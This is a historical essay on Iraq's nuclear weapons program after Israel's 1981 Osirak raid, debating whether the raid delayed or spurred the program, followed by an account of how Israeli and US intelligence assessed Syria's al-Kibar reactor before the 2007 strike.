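*Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons* (Albright 1997) recounts that Iraq formally decided to enrich uranium in late 1981 and set up an Office of Studies and Development under Jafar. David Albright took part in the inspections after the war and interviewed many of the people involved. Jafar told inspectors that the raid had been a good catalyst for enrichment and that Iraq could not have carried out the program without the raid. He had an obvious reason to blame Israel, but the dates fit his account.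 However, Iraqi scientists had been evaluating enrichment before the raid and had worked on some of the technology for magnetic separation in the 1970s.

### From plutonium to magnets and centrifuges

In the second half of 1981, Iraqi scientists compared methods of enriching uranium. They ranked electromagnetic separation first and gaseous diffusion second, and judged centrifuges too difficult. Electromagnetic separation suited a country with few experienced engineers. The United States had declassified much of the technology after the Second World War, export controls did not cover the main equipment, and the machines had no fast-spinning parts. If one separator broke down, the others could keep running. But the method was expensive, needed a lot of labor and would take years to develop.

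Iraq kept pursuing plutonium at first. It tried to replace Osirak, but France declined to rebuild the reactor, even though Saudi Arabia had agreed to help pay. Iraq also asked companies in several countries about building a reactor underground, according to the later part of Albright's report, posted at exportcontrols.info. The cost estimates were huge, and one firm warned that foreign intelligence agencies would probably find the reactor anyway.

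In 1985 Iraq began Project 182, a secret plan for a 40-megawatt reactor that could have made 8 to 10 kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium a year. The designers wanted a containment building that could survive a direct missile hit, and they planned to salvage pumps and heat exchangers from Osirak. Iraq stopped the project at the design stage in 1988 because it lacked heavy water and the enrichment programs needed the same experts and workshops.

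Work on the magnets went slowly. Jafar's team first separated uranium in January 1986, and in April 1987 Iraq hired a Yugoslav firm to put up the buildings for a full-scale plant at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, for about $110 million. Iraq planned to run 90 separators there and produce 15 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium a year. Iraqi crews built a twin plant on their own at Ash Sharqat, about 200 kilometers northwest of the capital. According to Albright, Iraq built two plants so that if an enemy found and destroyed one, the other might survive.

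By January 1991 Tarmiya had only eight working separators. In their best month they produced about 150 grams of uranium enriched to 4 percent, roughly a twentieth of what the designers had intended. By then the whole magnet program had made about 1.3 kilograms of low-enriched uranium and almost none at higher enrichment.

Centrifuges became the better prospect only because Iraq found foreign help. In August 1987 Saddam moved the failing gaseous diffusion group to a new site at Rashdiya under his son-in-law Hussein Kamel, and told it to develop centrifuges. A year later the German engineer Bruno Stemmler brought secret centrifuge drawings to Baghdad, and eventually handed over about 70 classified technical reports. Another German, Karl Heinz Schaab, supplied carbon-fiber rotors and, according to the Iraqis, helped assemble the first prototype in the spring of 1990. The team started running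 a machine with uranium gas in July. Its declared goal was 1,000 centrifuges making 10 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium a year, starting in 1994.

Iraq told inspectors that it did not formally decide to build a weapon until 1988, with the first one due in the summer of 1991. But at a 1985 meeting, a director at the Iraqi Atomic Energy Commission had promised Saddam a bomb by 1990, according to three scientists from the program whose book is summarized in Musings on Iraq's *Review Unrevealed Milestones in the Iraqi National Nuclear Program 1981-1991* (2024). The promise shocked the director's colleagues, who had not agreed to it and whose work was still theoretical.

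### The crash program of 1990

When Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990, it had not made any bomb material of its own. In mid-August its leaders ordered scientists to make one weapon within six months from the highly enriched uranium fuel that France and the Soviet Union had supplied for its reactors. The fuel was under IAEA safeguards. Iraq had 39.5 kilograms of this uranium, enriched to 84 percent on average, and about 12 kilograms of it had come from France. Israel's bombs had not hit the French uranium or the small French reactor that used it.

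The Iraqis planned to divert the fuel after the IAEA's routine inspection in November 1990, the Middle East Policy Council reports. They built a chemical plant at Tuwaitha to extract the uranium, and it was ready for radioactive material just before the allied bombing in January 1991. Technicians had cut the aluminum ends off one fuel element, but the bombing destroyed the plant before they could extract any uranium.

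Inspectors later concluded that Iraq could not have met the six-month deadline. Several thought Iraq could have finished a device by the end of 1991, perhaps by the middle of the year, if it had solved its remaining design problems. A warhead small enough for one of its missiles would have taken much longer.

### Treaty membership as cover

After the raid, a government task force considered whether Iraq should leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. David Kay, who had led three IAEA inspections in Iraq, described the debate in a talk at the Monterey Institute (Kay 1993). By his account, the diplomats wanted to stay because leaving would attract attention, while the scientists wanted to leave because the treaty had not protected the reactor. Saddam asked Jafar whether membership would hinder the secret program in any way, and Jafar immediately said it would not.

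In Reiter's account, Jafar argued for staying in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, telling Saddam, "Better we stay inside and learn how to deceive them." Accounts differ on who made the case, but Iraq stayed in. IAEA inspectors could then confirm that Osirak was in ruins, but they could not search for undeclared plants.

Iraq also studied how the inspectors worked. An Iraqi physicist, Abdul-Wahid al-Saji, had served as an IAEA inspector. According to Khidhir Hamza, the defector whose statements about Osirak changed over time, escorts at Tuwaitha led inspectors along set routes that avoided the secret research buildings, and staff rehearsed their answers for days beforehand. The agency learned of many of those buildings only when it received aerial photographs after the war.

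### What foreign intelligence missed

According to a former weapons inspector cited by Reiter, the KGB taught the Iraqis to disperse their factories, hide sources of heat from satellites, and build walls that would blow away in an explosion and leave the rest of the structure ready for quick repair. The United States unintentionally helped by giving Iraq satellite intelligence during the Iran-Iraq War, from which the Iraqis worked out what American satellites could see.

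The Iraqis used this knowledge at Tarmiya. American analysts had a weak report from a human source that it might be a nuclear site. Kay recounted that they dismissed the idea after looking at photographs because they saw no security fence, anti-aircraft guns or power lines. The site didn't need a fence because Iraq had put a military exclusion zone at least 50 kilometers across around it. Iraq brought in 150 megawatts through 25 kilometers of buried cable because someone had told the Iraqis that photo analysts look for electricity.

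According to Kay, the allies first bombed Tarmiya in 1991 because it was on a list of secondary targets and a pilot had leftover bombs. Two days later, Kay says, photographs showed five huge cranes pulling what looked like giant frisbees from the wreckage. Nobody knew what they were, so the air force bombed the site again. Musings on Iraq reports that the Iraqi scientists' book also describes the bombing of the program's main site as an accident.

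Analysts had not expected anyone to use magnets to enrich uranium, because they considered the method obsolete and assumed that a plant needing so much power would be easy to detect. The inspectors' discovery of the magnets in 1991 was a major surprise. That September, the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control's *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program* quoted officials and experts who described an effort far larger than they had first suspected.

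Bombing destroyed a good deal of the program but left important parts intact, and inspectors had to find and dismantle the rest. The inspectors did not learn about the crash program until Hussein Kamel defected in August 1995. Iraq then handed over more than 500,000 pages of documents and enough carbon fiber for over 1,000 centrifuges.

### How large was the program?

Many accounts say that Iraq's program grew from 400 scientists and $400 million before the raid to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion afterward. In 2012, Colin Kahl cited these figures from Reiter as evidence that the attack had backfired (quoted in RealClearWorld's *The New Conventional Wisdom on Osirak?*, 2012).

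Reiter cited Jafar's memoir and a television interview with Hamza, CNN's *National Terrorism Alert Goes Up; Interview With Saddam's Bomb Maker*, which aired on 7 February 2003, about six weeks before the United States invaded Iraq. Hamza, who supported the invasion, said that "we were 400" when Israel attacked and that "we became 7,000 with a $10 billion investment". The transcript is garbled where he mentions $400 million, but he seems to mean money already spent on the French reactor and the Italian laboratories.

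Hamza is a poor witness to rely on alone. Hussein Kamel called him a "professional liar", and Albright, who had written an article with him, came to think he exaggerated his experiences. Former CIA director James Woolsey and former Pentagon official Richard Perle defended him.

The later pair of figures, however, had circulated long before the interview. Kay testified in October 1991 at the hearings published as the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Nuclear proliferation* (1991), and the Middle East Policy Council reports that he counted about 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers on the nuclear side. He gave a larger total for everyone working on Iraq's unconventional weapons and missiles in testimony held by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee.

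| Source | People | Cost | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts in September 1991 (Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control) | 10,000 or more | Billions of dollars | Nuclear program |
| Kay's testimony in October 1991 (Middle East Policy Council) | 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers | Not given | Nuclear program |
| Early estimate and later revision (Middle East Policy Council) | Not given | $5 billion, later doubled | Nuclear program |
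| Kay, February 1993 | Not given | $7 billion to $12 billion | Nuclear program |
| CIA in 1993 (Albright) | More than 7,000 scientists and technicians | Not given | Nuclear staff still in Iraq |
| Albright | Not given | More than $1 billion | Enrichment only |
| Kay's other testimony (Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee) | More than 40,000 | More than $20 billion | All unconventional weapons and missiles |

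The figure of 7,000 scientists is reasonable for 1991, and $10 billion is within the range of informed guesses, but there is much less evidence for the starting figures. The comparison also covers ten years, during which Iraq fought and ended a war with Iran, Hussein Kamel took over most of the weapons effort, and German engineers began selling their help. Iraq did not order its first enrichment plant until almost six years after the raid. The program certainly grew, but it is impossible to tell from the figures how much of that growth was a response to the raid.

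### When would Iraq have had a bomb?

For any bomb outside the crash program, Iraq needed its own enriched uranium. In 1990 Jafar expected the 1,000 centrifuges to be ready by 1993 or 1994. Iraq would by then have had enough enriched uranium for one bomb, and would have produced 10 kilograms a year after that. After the war, the head of the centrifuge program told Albright that Iraq was unlikely to have had 1,000 centrifuges running before 1997 or 1998.

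Albright made his own projection, which he called speculative. He assumed that Tarmiya would produce 10 kilograms a year from 1995, that Iraq would have 120 centrifuges in early 1993 and 2,500 by early 1997, and that each bomb would need 15 kilograms. His table at exportcontrols.info combines the output of Tarmiya and the centrifuges, and reaches 14 kilograms in 1994, 34 in 1995 and 63 in 1996. Iraq would have been one kilogram short of a bomb in 1994 and would have had enough for two in 1995.

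Reiter cites Albright as predicting enough material for two bombs by 1995, which matches the 34 kilograms in the table. In his own text, Albright is slightly more cautious, predicting the first bomb by 1995 and a total of two in 1996. Assuming that each bomb needed more material would not change the date much, since Iraq would also have passed the IAEA's 25-kilogram threshold during 1995. Kay thought that if Saddam had waited until 1994 to invade Kuwait, he would have had a nuclear weapon by then.

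### Capacity: did the raid delay a bomb?

The raid could have affected Iraq's capacity to build a bomb, Saddam Hussein's desire for one, and how easily outsiders could see the program. People who disagree about whether the raid succeeded are often talking about different effects.

Fields recalls in *Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981* that Israel claimed to have set Iraq back by at least a decade. Jeremy Tamsett argued that the strike delayed Iraq substantially in a 2004 article that Reiter considers the best argued on that side. Tamsett reasoned that losing Osirak forced Iraq to switch from plutonium to uranium enrichment, where it could not overcome problems of supply, science and engineering. Without the raid, he added, Iraq could have spent the same money on secret plutonium reactors. He took the fact that Iraq had no bomb in 1991 as proof that the raid worked.

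This argument holds only if Osirak would have been a good source of plutonium and Iraq could have run it for that purpose without France cutting off the fuel. Tamsett assumed the reactor would produce 25 kilograms a year, three times the Israeli estimate and more than even Roger Richter had claimed. His claim about secret reactors is no more convincing. Iraq started Project 182 only after France refused to replace Osirak, and after three years it had only designs, some of which relied on parts from the bombed reactor.

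Reiter argues that without the strike, Osirak would have stayed under supervision and produced little or no plutonium for weapons. The crash program weakens this argument. In 1990 Iraq was ready to seize inspected fuel and accept the consequences, so fear of detection would not always have restrained Saddam. Iraq's dependence on French fuel would have been a better safeguard. Yet a working Osirak could also have left Iraq with more weapons-grade uranium to seize in 1990, unless France had taken back the used fuel or switched to its low-enriched Caramel fuel.

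Reiter also argues that Iraq would have had no bomb by 1991 even with enough plutonium, because its engineers had not finished the explosive lenses or the neutron initiator, the part that starts the chain reaction. This argument is weaker than it looks, because the raid may well have delayed that work. Iraq told inspectors that it decided in 1988 to build a weapon because it expected to have enriched uranium within a few years. If it had expected to have plutonium in 1984, it might well have started the design work sooner.

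Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, takes a position between the two, using new Iraqi sources, including interviews with Jafar. She finds that the attack forced Iraq onto a harder and slower technical route but also led it to start a covert weapons program. That program was grossly inefficient, but a decade later it had brought Iraq to the threshold of a weapons capability.

Her finding partly supports Tamsett, since enriching uranium was harder than running a reactor that France had already built. But a slower route delays a bomb only if the country would otherwise have taken the faster one. She writes that before June 1981 Iraq's pursuit of a weapon was "both directionless and disorganized", and that Iraq lacked the larger, uninspected facilities a real program would have needed. Betts, in *The Osirak fallacy*, goes further and sees no evidence of any delay.

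Yadlin's defense of the raid, that Iraq's program stayed out of action for longer than anyone expected, holds for the reactor but not for the weapons effort, which had a new organization within months. The 1991 war and the inspections after it finally stopped that effort, and Iraq faced both because it had invaded Kuwait.

### Motive: did the raid make Saddam more determined?

Saddam wanted nuclear weapons before Israel attacked. Hal Brands and David Palkki showed this in 2011 using Iraqi records that American forces captured after 2003. According to the Arms Control Association, the records show that he repeatedly told aides in private meetings between 1978 and 1981 that Iraq needed nuclear weapons to confront Israel. Brands and Palkki think such statements justify the alarm about his aims. These private remarks are better evidence than his public speeches because he had no foreign audience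 to impress.

The records show that Saddam wanted nuclear weapons before the raid, but Braut-Hegghammer's finding that the raid created the weapons program can also be true. Her interviews show how little his government had done to get them. In an earlier article, which Media Matters' *WSJ Distorts Osirak Strike Outcome To Justify Pre-Emptive Strike* (2011) quotes, she wrote that Iraq had not yet acted on Saddam's ambition "in a serious or determined manner". In September 1981, the program acquired a separate organization with its own staff, ample money and a clear mandate from him.

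Saddam may have ordered a bomb before the raid. Reiter reports that in December 1979 he directly commanded his scientists to defy the treaty and build one, but Reiter's source is again Hamza. Other scientists deny that the reactor was meant for weapons. Lewis (2005), in *Osirak Revisited*, called the scientists "unanimous" about this, but that overlooks Hamza, who had told CNN that he went to France to buy the reactor for that purpose. The scientists who blame the raid for the program were also defending their country's record and their own.

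Even without the raid, Saddam might have turned to secret enrichment if inspectors had prevented him from using Osirak. Iraq was at war with Iran, which had also bombed Tuwaitha, and Israel had its own nuclear weapons. Reiter concedes this possibility but thinks the raid made the turn happen sooner. Jafar's release is good evidence for that, because Saddam had kept Jafar, his best physicist, locked up for well over a year and brought him back three months after the attack. The American investigators who searched Iraq after 2003 reached a similar view of the cause, but they dated the turn to a more secret enrichment program to the mid-1980s and attributed it partly to Iraq's failure to replace the reactor.

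Brands and Palkki's evidence also does not settle what effect the raid had. If Saddam was as determined as they believe, Israel had good reason to fear him, but also to expect that he would try again.

### Visibility: what outsiders stopped seeing

Before the raid, foreign governments knew where Iraq's most important nuclear facility was, who was building it and roughly how much plutonium it could make. They disagreed about Iraq's intentions and how well inspections would work. After 1981 they did not know that the main facilities existed. The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* warns that a strike can drive a program into secrecy and create "a false sense of security". Jafar told inspectors that Iraq planned to let Israel believe it had destroyed the program, accept the world's sympathy and carry on in secret.

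Tamsett argued that the raid hindered Iraq's weapons program by drawing attention to Iraq and making sensitive equipment harder to buy. Iraq's purchases in the 1980s are hard to reconcile with this. Reiter lists a high-speed Japanese camera, a German X-ray machine for studying explosions, and centrifuge technology from West Germany. Export controls did tighten toward the end of the decade, but the embargo after the invasion of Kuwait did far more damage to the program.

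Lewis reduced the dispute to a choice between a plutonium reactor under safeguards and a secret enrichment program, and said he would rather face the reactor. That is a fair choice if the raid caused the secret program. If Saddam would have started one anyway, then without the raid Iraq would have had both the safeguarded reactor and secret enrichment, and outsiders might have missed the enrichment just as they did after the raid.

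Without the strike, Iraq's early work would probably at least have been harder to hide, because Iraq developed both its magnets and its gaseous diffusion equipment at Tuwaitha, the same complex as Osirak. French technicians would have been working there for most of the decade. After the raid, Iraq only had to keep the occasional IAEA inspector away from the new buildings.

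## The Syrian reactor in 2007: how Israel and the United States judged the evidence

Syria kept al-Kibar secret, whereas Iraq had bought Osirak openly. No foreign government was sure the Syrian building was a reactor until March 2007, about six years after construction began and six months before Israeli aircraft destroyed it. Israeli and American officials then studied the same photographs and agreed that the building contained a reactor. Israeli Prime Minister Ehud Olmert asked President George W. Bush to bomb it, but Bush refused and Israel carried out the strike alone.

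### An unlikely suspect

In the early 2000s few specialists expected Syria to try for a nuclear weapon. Most thought it relied on chemical weapons to balance Israel's presumed nuclear arsenal, according to World Politics Review's *The Lessons of Israel's 2007 Strike on a Suspected Syrian Nuclear Reactor*. Makovsky's *The Silent Strike* (2012), which draws on interviews with about two dozen Israeli and American officials, reports that Syria had tried to buy research reactors from Argentina and Russia in the 1990s, but American pressure ended both deals.

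Israel began to look harder at Syria because it had badly underestimated how far Libya's nuclear weapons program had advanced. The Libyan leader, Muammar Gaddafi, admitted to the program in late 2003. Libya had bought much of it from Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer who sold nuclear technology privately. *Outside the Box* (Melman 2018) reports that Israel's military intelligence chiefs then ordered analysts to reread all the evidence in their files, and that the analysts found reports of visits by Khan to Syria. By late 2004 officers in both military intelligence and the Mossad suspected that Syria was doing something nuclear. The reports about Khan were a lucky lead, because Syria's supplier turned out to be North Korea.

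### From a suspicious building to a reactor

In the summer of 2006, Israeli military intelligence noticed an isolated and well-hidden building near Deir ez-Zor. Its head, Amos Yadlin, told Olmert that the building might be a reactor but that he had no conclusive evidence. *When Israel Destroyed Syria's Nuclear Reactor* (Wertman 2022), which draws on interviews with both men, reports that by 1 November Yadlin's analysts had concluded that the site probably had a nuclear use. *The Attack on the Nuclear Reactor in Syria* (Yadlin and Siman-Tov 2018) recounts that they had found a building whose purpose was deliberately concealed and had identified people who might be leading a project, so Israel knew where to look.

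Meir Dagan, the director of the Mossad, and his deputy Ram Ben-Barak dismissed the assessment. They thought Syria lacked the scientists and organization to build a reactor, let alone build one unnoticed. The disagreement became open late that year, when John Negroponte, the US director of national intelligence, visited Mossad headquarters. Al-Monitor (2018) recounts that a military intelligence colonel, Eli Ben-Meir, opened his presentation with three slides on Syrian nuclear activity. The Mossad's intelligence chief was furious because he had not authorized the topic and his service had concluded that there was no such activity. The Americans also rejected the idea.

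The Mossad's leaders had a better reason to doubt that Syria was building a reactor than a low opinion of its engineers. Tamir Pardo, who later headed the service, said it had penetrated Syria so thoroughly that missing such a large project seemed inconceivable, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israel's intelligence battle over 2007 Syrian nuclear operation*. But this argument assumed that the builders communicated in ways the Mossad could intercept, and they had avoided doing so. General Muhammad Suleiman, who ran the project for President Bashar al-Assad, kept it separate from the rest of the Syrian military and sent important messages by motorcycle courier in wax-sealed envelopes. Even Syria's army chief of staff did not know about the reactor, according to Ynet's *Ex-CIA director*.

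The Mossad kept investigating a theory it did not believe. Ben-Barak told The Jerusalem Post that it ran several operations, most of which gave no clear answer either way. Then, in the first days of March 2007, Ibrahim Othman, the head of Syria's Atomic Energy Commission, went to Vienna for a meeting of the IAEA's board. Mossad agents entered his lodgings while he was out, copied material from his computer and left within an hour. (Makovsky calls the place his home, Melman calls it a hotel room, and a German magazine put the theft in London.)

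The material included about three dozen color photographs taken in and around the building. They showed North Korean workers at the site and a reactor very similar to the one at Yongbyon, where North Korea had made the plutonium for its first nuclear test the previous October. Dagan took the findings to Olmert on 8 March, according to Makovsky, or on 13 March, according to Wertman. A source close to the debate told The Jerusalem Post that even military intelligence had not been certain until it saw the photographs. Proto Thema's *Israel goes public on 2007 destruction of suspected Syrian reactor, warns region* (2018) quotes an Israeli intelligence report dated 30 March, which stated flatly that Syria had set up a reactor to produce plutonium.

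Olmert asked a small team led by Yaakov Amidror to check the finding. Amidror was a former head of research in military intelligence, the service that had first raised the suspicion. The team confirmed that the building was a reactor. It also concluded that the reactor would threaten Israel's existence once complete, so Israel should destroy it without delay. In Wertman's account, the team reached the second conclusion without finding a reprocessing plant or any work on a warhead. The Americans later accepted that the building was a reactor but, without such evidence, did not draw the second conclusion.

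The last Israeli evidence was soil that commandos from the army's Sayeret Matkal unit had brought back from the site by 31 August. Makovsky dates the mission to June. The soil contained tiny traces of uranium, which the Israelis took as a sign that the reactor was about to start. This inference seems fairly weak. Ordinary soil contains a little uranium, so the traces would matter only if they had clearly come from processed material. Even then, they might show that fuel had reached the site, but not when anyone would load it. American officials later said that the Syrians had not loaded any before the strike.

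### How close Israel came to missing it

The United States estimated that work on the reactor began in 2001 and that the last visible part, the cooling system, was complete in early August 2007. Olmert received the photographs about five months earlier. Israel Defense's *Former Mossad Chief on Syrian Reactor* reports that Pardo called the long delay a resounding failure and the discovery luck. He said the agents did not know what they had brought home even after they returned. Harel and Benn write in *No Longer a Secret* that several top intelligence figures considered the delay Israel's worst intelligence failure since the surprise attack that began the Yom Kippur War of 1973.

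Yadlin and Siman-Tov disagree. They call the reactor a "strategic surprise" but not a failure, because Israel found it before it was running. That is a generous standard, and Yadlin was judging his own service. Pardo was not neutral either, since the Mossad had spent months rejecting a warning that turned out to be correct.

Michael Hayden, then director of the CIA, claimed in a 2008 speech that the United States would soon have identified the reactor even if Othman had left his computer in Damascus. He said that American analysts had already marked the building as suspicious, and that in the spring of 2007 the Syrians laid pipes to the Euphrates for a massive cooling system. Jeffrey Lewis, who reprinted the speech in Arms Control Wonk's *Hayden on Al Kibar* (2008), was wary of an account so flattering to the CIA. Four former Bush officials recalled in *The Right Call on the Syrian Threat*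 (Abrams, Cohen and Edelman, 2011) that no analyst could tell them a reactor existed until April 2007, when Israel provided the evidence.

Hayden's claim is still plausible, because a cooling system of that size is hard to explain away. But Israel's ministers first heard about the cooling channels in early June. If the investigation had started then, Israel would have had about three months to do what actually took six.

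### What the CIA made of the photographs

The CIA had been collecting clues for years. In the *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008), anonymous officials told reporters that information obtained in 2001 had revealed contacts between North Korean nuclear personnel and senior Syrians, which probably began around 1997. By 2003 analysts thought the contacts probably concerned nuclear matters. In 2005 they learned of a joint project somewhere near Deir ez-Zor, searched satellite pictures and found a large building close to the Euphrates.

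Nothing visible from outside identified the building as a reactor. Analysts labeled it "enigmatic", and Hayden said it looked like a Walmart from the air. It had no massive electricity supply, ventilation or cooling system, and the Syrians had added thin outer walls and a false roof to hide an outline much like that of the reactor at Yongbyon.

In April 2007 Dagan brought copies of the photographs to Hayden's office. Hayden did not suspect the Mossad of faking them, but he did not know where they had come from, so he had his experts look for signs of forgery. They doubted some lettering on the side of a truck in one picture but found nothing wrong with the rest. Then they compared the photographs with satellite images, and the windows, doors and holes in the walls all matched. An analyst could trace one ventilation duct from inside the reactor hall, out through a window, to where it appeared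 in a satellite image. The photographs covered several stages of construction, including the period before the building was disguised.

The analysts also considered other explanations. A power plant would have needed turbines and power lines, and the site had neither. It had no pipes for irrigation or water treatment. The reactor was poorly suited to research, and Syria already had better facilities for that. The analysts thought it unlikely that North Korea had built the reactor for its own use, as a secret replacement for Yongbyon.

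One former official remembered Bush's order to his intelligence chiefs as "Gotta be secret, and gotta be sure." The two demands conflicted, because the usual way to become surer is to show the evidence to more people. The CIA responded by using red teams, small groups assigned to challenge a conclusion or test it independently. Zenko's *Red Teaming Nuclear Intelligence* describes two teams that worked separately and included nobody who already knew about the case.

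One team was a single private analyst with a top-secret clearance. The agencies asked him to make the case that the building was a reactor, and gave him the pictures without telling him where it was. Within a few days he told them, "That's a North Korean reactor." The other team was a group of senior CIA weapons analysts, whom Hayden told to prove that it was something else. They spent a week considering whether the building was connected to chemical weapons, missiles or rockets, or was a secret vanity project of Assad's, but the photographs of the interior ruled out each idea. Their best alternative was that Syria had built a fake reactor, perhaps because Assad wanted somebody to bomb it.

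The second exercise was the better test because a team spent a week looking for another explanation for the building and failed to find one. In the first, the analyst was asked to find a reactor in pictures of one and would probably have done so anyway, although his naming North Korea without knowing the location is some evidence. Hayden writes in his memoir that he also asked for the best case that the plutonium was not meant for a weapon. The results that Zenko reports concern only what the building was, which nobody at the White House disputed by June.

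### Hayden's four judgments

On 17 June, Bush met his advisers in the Yellow Oval Room of the White House residence, which kept the meeting off his public schedule. Hayden gave them four judgments, each with a confidence level, an intelligence agency's rating of how well the evidence supports a judgment.

| Judgment | Confidence | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The building was a nuclear reactor | High | Interior photographs that matched satellite pictures |
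| Syria and North Korea had cooperated on nuclear matters for about ten years | High | Reports of contacts since about 1997 |
| North Korea had helped build this reactor | Medium | Its likeness to Yongbyon, a cargo shipment in 2006, and North Korean nuclear officials in the area |
| The reactor was part of a weapons program | Low | No other plausible use |

Some accounts, including Doran's *Red Light, Green Light*, a review of Yaakov Katz's book on the raid, describe confidence in the third judgment as high. But the officials who briefed reporters in 2008 said explicitly that it was medium at the time of the strike and rose because of what North Koreans did afterward.

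The fourth judgment was the problem because Syria would also have needed a reprocessing plant and engineers to design a warhead to get a bomb from the reactor. Hayden told Bush that he had found neither. The CIA also had not found a plant that could make the reactor's uranium fuel.

People have since argued about what "low" meant. In 2011 the journalist Bob Woodward reported that Hayden had stressed the word to underline his uncertainty, and had told others that he shaped the presentation to discourage a strike. Hayden replied, in an article carried by the Bangor Daily News, that he had told the president the reactor was part of a weapons program, because he could think of no other use for it and no other reason for Syria to take such a risk. He wrote that the rating was low because his analysts could not identify the rest of the program.

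Hayden had a reputation to protect by then, but the 2008 briefing supports him. At the briefing, three years before the quarrel with Woodward, an official told reporters, "We believe it, but it's low based on the physical evidence." Another explained that the rating described only how much evidence the analysts had, not how sure they were. The White House also said publicly, in its *Statement by the Press Secretary* (2008), that the reactor "was not intended for peaceful purposes".

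The analysts reached their conclusion by elimination. The reactor could not generate electricity and was a poor research tool, so they inferred that it was meant to produce plutonium, and they saw no use for the plutonium except in weapons. That argument is reasonable, but it includes no direct evidence of a weapon. People who hear "low confidence" will probably take it to mean "we doubt it", even if the speaker didn't mean that.

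Lewis could not see why the missing plant reassured anyone. In *Revisiting Bush's Decision on Al Kibar* (Arms Control Wonk, 2011), he asked whether the CIA might not have known where it was, and cited a 1978 US government report on how quickly and secretly a country could build one. He wondered whether officials had an undisclosed reason to think Syria could not get fuel, but he had no evidence that they did. Abrams and his co-authors add that the CIA suspected that three other Syrian sites were connected to al-Kibar.

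A reprocessing plant has no spent fuel to process until a reactor has run. The lack of such a plant in June 2007 suggested that a Syrian bomb was still some way off, but it was much weaker evidence about what Syria wanted the reactor for.

### Why Bush said no

Vice President Dick Cheney wanted the United States to destroy the reactor. He had been asking for years about reports of North Korean nuclear officials in Syria, and analysts had told him they had little hard evidence of nuclear cooperation. After North Korea's nuclear test in October 2006, Bush had publicly warned it not to pass nuclear material to others. Cheney thought Syria, North Korea and Iran would all notice if Bush now did nothing. He also remembered how far the CIA had underestimated Iraq's nuclear program before 1991.

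Robert Gates, the secretary of defense, and Condoleezza Rice, the secretary of state, opposed a strike by either the United States or Israel. Both accepted that the reactor must never run, but they feared a regional war while American troops were fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan. Gates said, half-jokingly, that "Every Administration gets one preëmptive war against a Muslim country" and that this one had already fought one. He suggested that Bush warn Olmert that an Israeli strike could endanger Israel's whole relationship with the United States. Rice had lost faith in Israel's army after it fought poorly in the summer of 2006 against Hezbollah, the armed Lebanese movement allied with Syria. She was also working on nuclear talks with North Korea and a Middle East peace conference, and a new war could have ruined both.

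Officials looked at other ways to stop the reactor. Commandos might not have been able to carry enough explosives, and the CIA's deputy director thought sabotage was unlikely to work. The remaining option was an ultimatum. The United States would publish the photographs and give Assad a few days or weeks to start dismantling the reactor under international supervision, and would threaten an attack if he refused. Bush chose a version of this on 12 July and telephoned Olmert the next morning.

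Olmert refused because he expected Assad to stall until the reactor was running. Israel also needed surprise, which publishing the photographs would have ruined. Elliott Abrams, then Bush's deputy national security adviser, imagined Assad surrounding the site with anti-aircraft weapons or putting a kindergarten next to it. Olmert told Bush that Israel would act alone. "We will not get in your way," Bush answered, according to Doran, and he promised to keep the secret. In August, according to Israel's defense minister, an American ship unloaded 35,000 tons of munitions and spare parts in Israel in case the raid led to war.

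Bush wrote in his memoir that he could not justify attacking a sovereign country unless his intelligence agencies would "stand up and say it's a weapons program." Hayden remembered instead that Bush concluded from the briefing that the danger was not imminent, "and therefore, we will not do this." Zenko, who interviewed senior officials, thinks Bush worried mainly about what another attack on a Muslim country would do to American interests.

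The low rating probably mattered less than Bush's memoir suggests. Gates and Rice objected to the consequences of an attack, and a photograph of a reprocessing plant would not have made war with Syria less likely. Abrams and his co-authors, some of whom favored an American strike, recall that senior officials agreed early on about Syria's intentions but disagreed about what to do. The rating did make it much harder for Bush to overrule Gates and Rice, because after Iraq few presidents would have wanted to explain a preventive strike when their own CIA director had said "low confidence".

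### The same facts and two standards

Yadlin and Siman-Tov write that the two governments shared all their information and agreed on the facts, but the governments differed over what those facts had to prove. Israel wanted to know whether a hostile neighbor was about to have a working plutonium reactor, and the photographs showed that it was. The United States wanted to know whether Syria had a weapons program and whether the threat was imminent. The Americans concluded that the threat was not imminent, because even with a finished reactor Syria would still have had no separated plutonium, no warhead and no missile to carry it.

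Israel also had more at stake than the United States. A Syrian bomb could have destroyed much of Israel, which shares a border with Syria. It would have been a serious problem for the United States, which was already fighting two wars in the region. A government with more to lose from waiting will reasonably act on weaker evidence, though Israel did not think the evidence was weak.

Each country was also trying to avoid repeating its last mistake. In 2002 American agencies had judged that Iraq had restarted its nuclear program, and the invasion the next year showed they were wrong. Hayden later called that estimate "a clean swing and a miss." His analysts were determined not to claim more than they could show, and Brookings' *Lessons of the Syrian Reactor* (2013) argues that the agencies were unwilling to support another major operation based mainly on intelligence. Israel had recently made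 the opposite mistake. It had failed to see how far Libya's nuclear program had progressed and had then nearly missed a reactor in neighboring Syria, so its leaders worried much more about finding out too late.

### How much time was left

As with Osirak, the deadline was when the reactor became hot. Israeli estimates of when this would happen varied by several months. In April 2007 Olmert told Bush that the reactor had to go by late August or early September. Israel's generals recommended striking no later than September or October, partly because they wanted any war to be over before winter. In mid-June experts told the new defense minister that he had about three months, but by August, according to Melman, the Israelis had concluded that they had until November. In a statement quoted by WGBH's *Israel acknowledges having bombed a suspected Syrian nuclear reactor in 2007* (2018), the military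 said in 2018 that it had expected the reactor to become active toward the end of 2007.

The water supply was the best physical clue to how close the reactor was to completion. In early June the Israeli cabinet learned that the Syrians were building two channels between the reactor and the Euphrates, one to bring in cooling water and the other to carry hot water back. With these channels, the reactor needed no cooling towers, which would have revealed it. American analysts judged that once the pipeline and pump house were finished in early August, Syria had no further visible work to do. They thought the reactor could then start at any time, although weeks or months of testing were more likely to come first.

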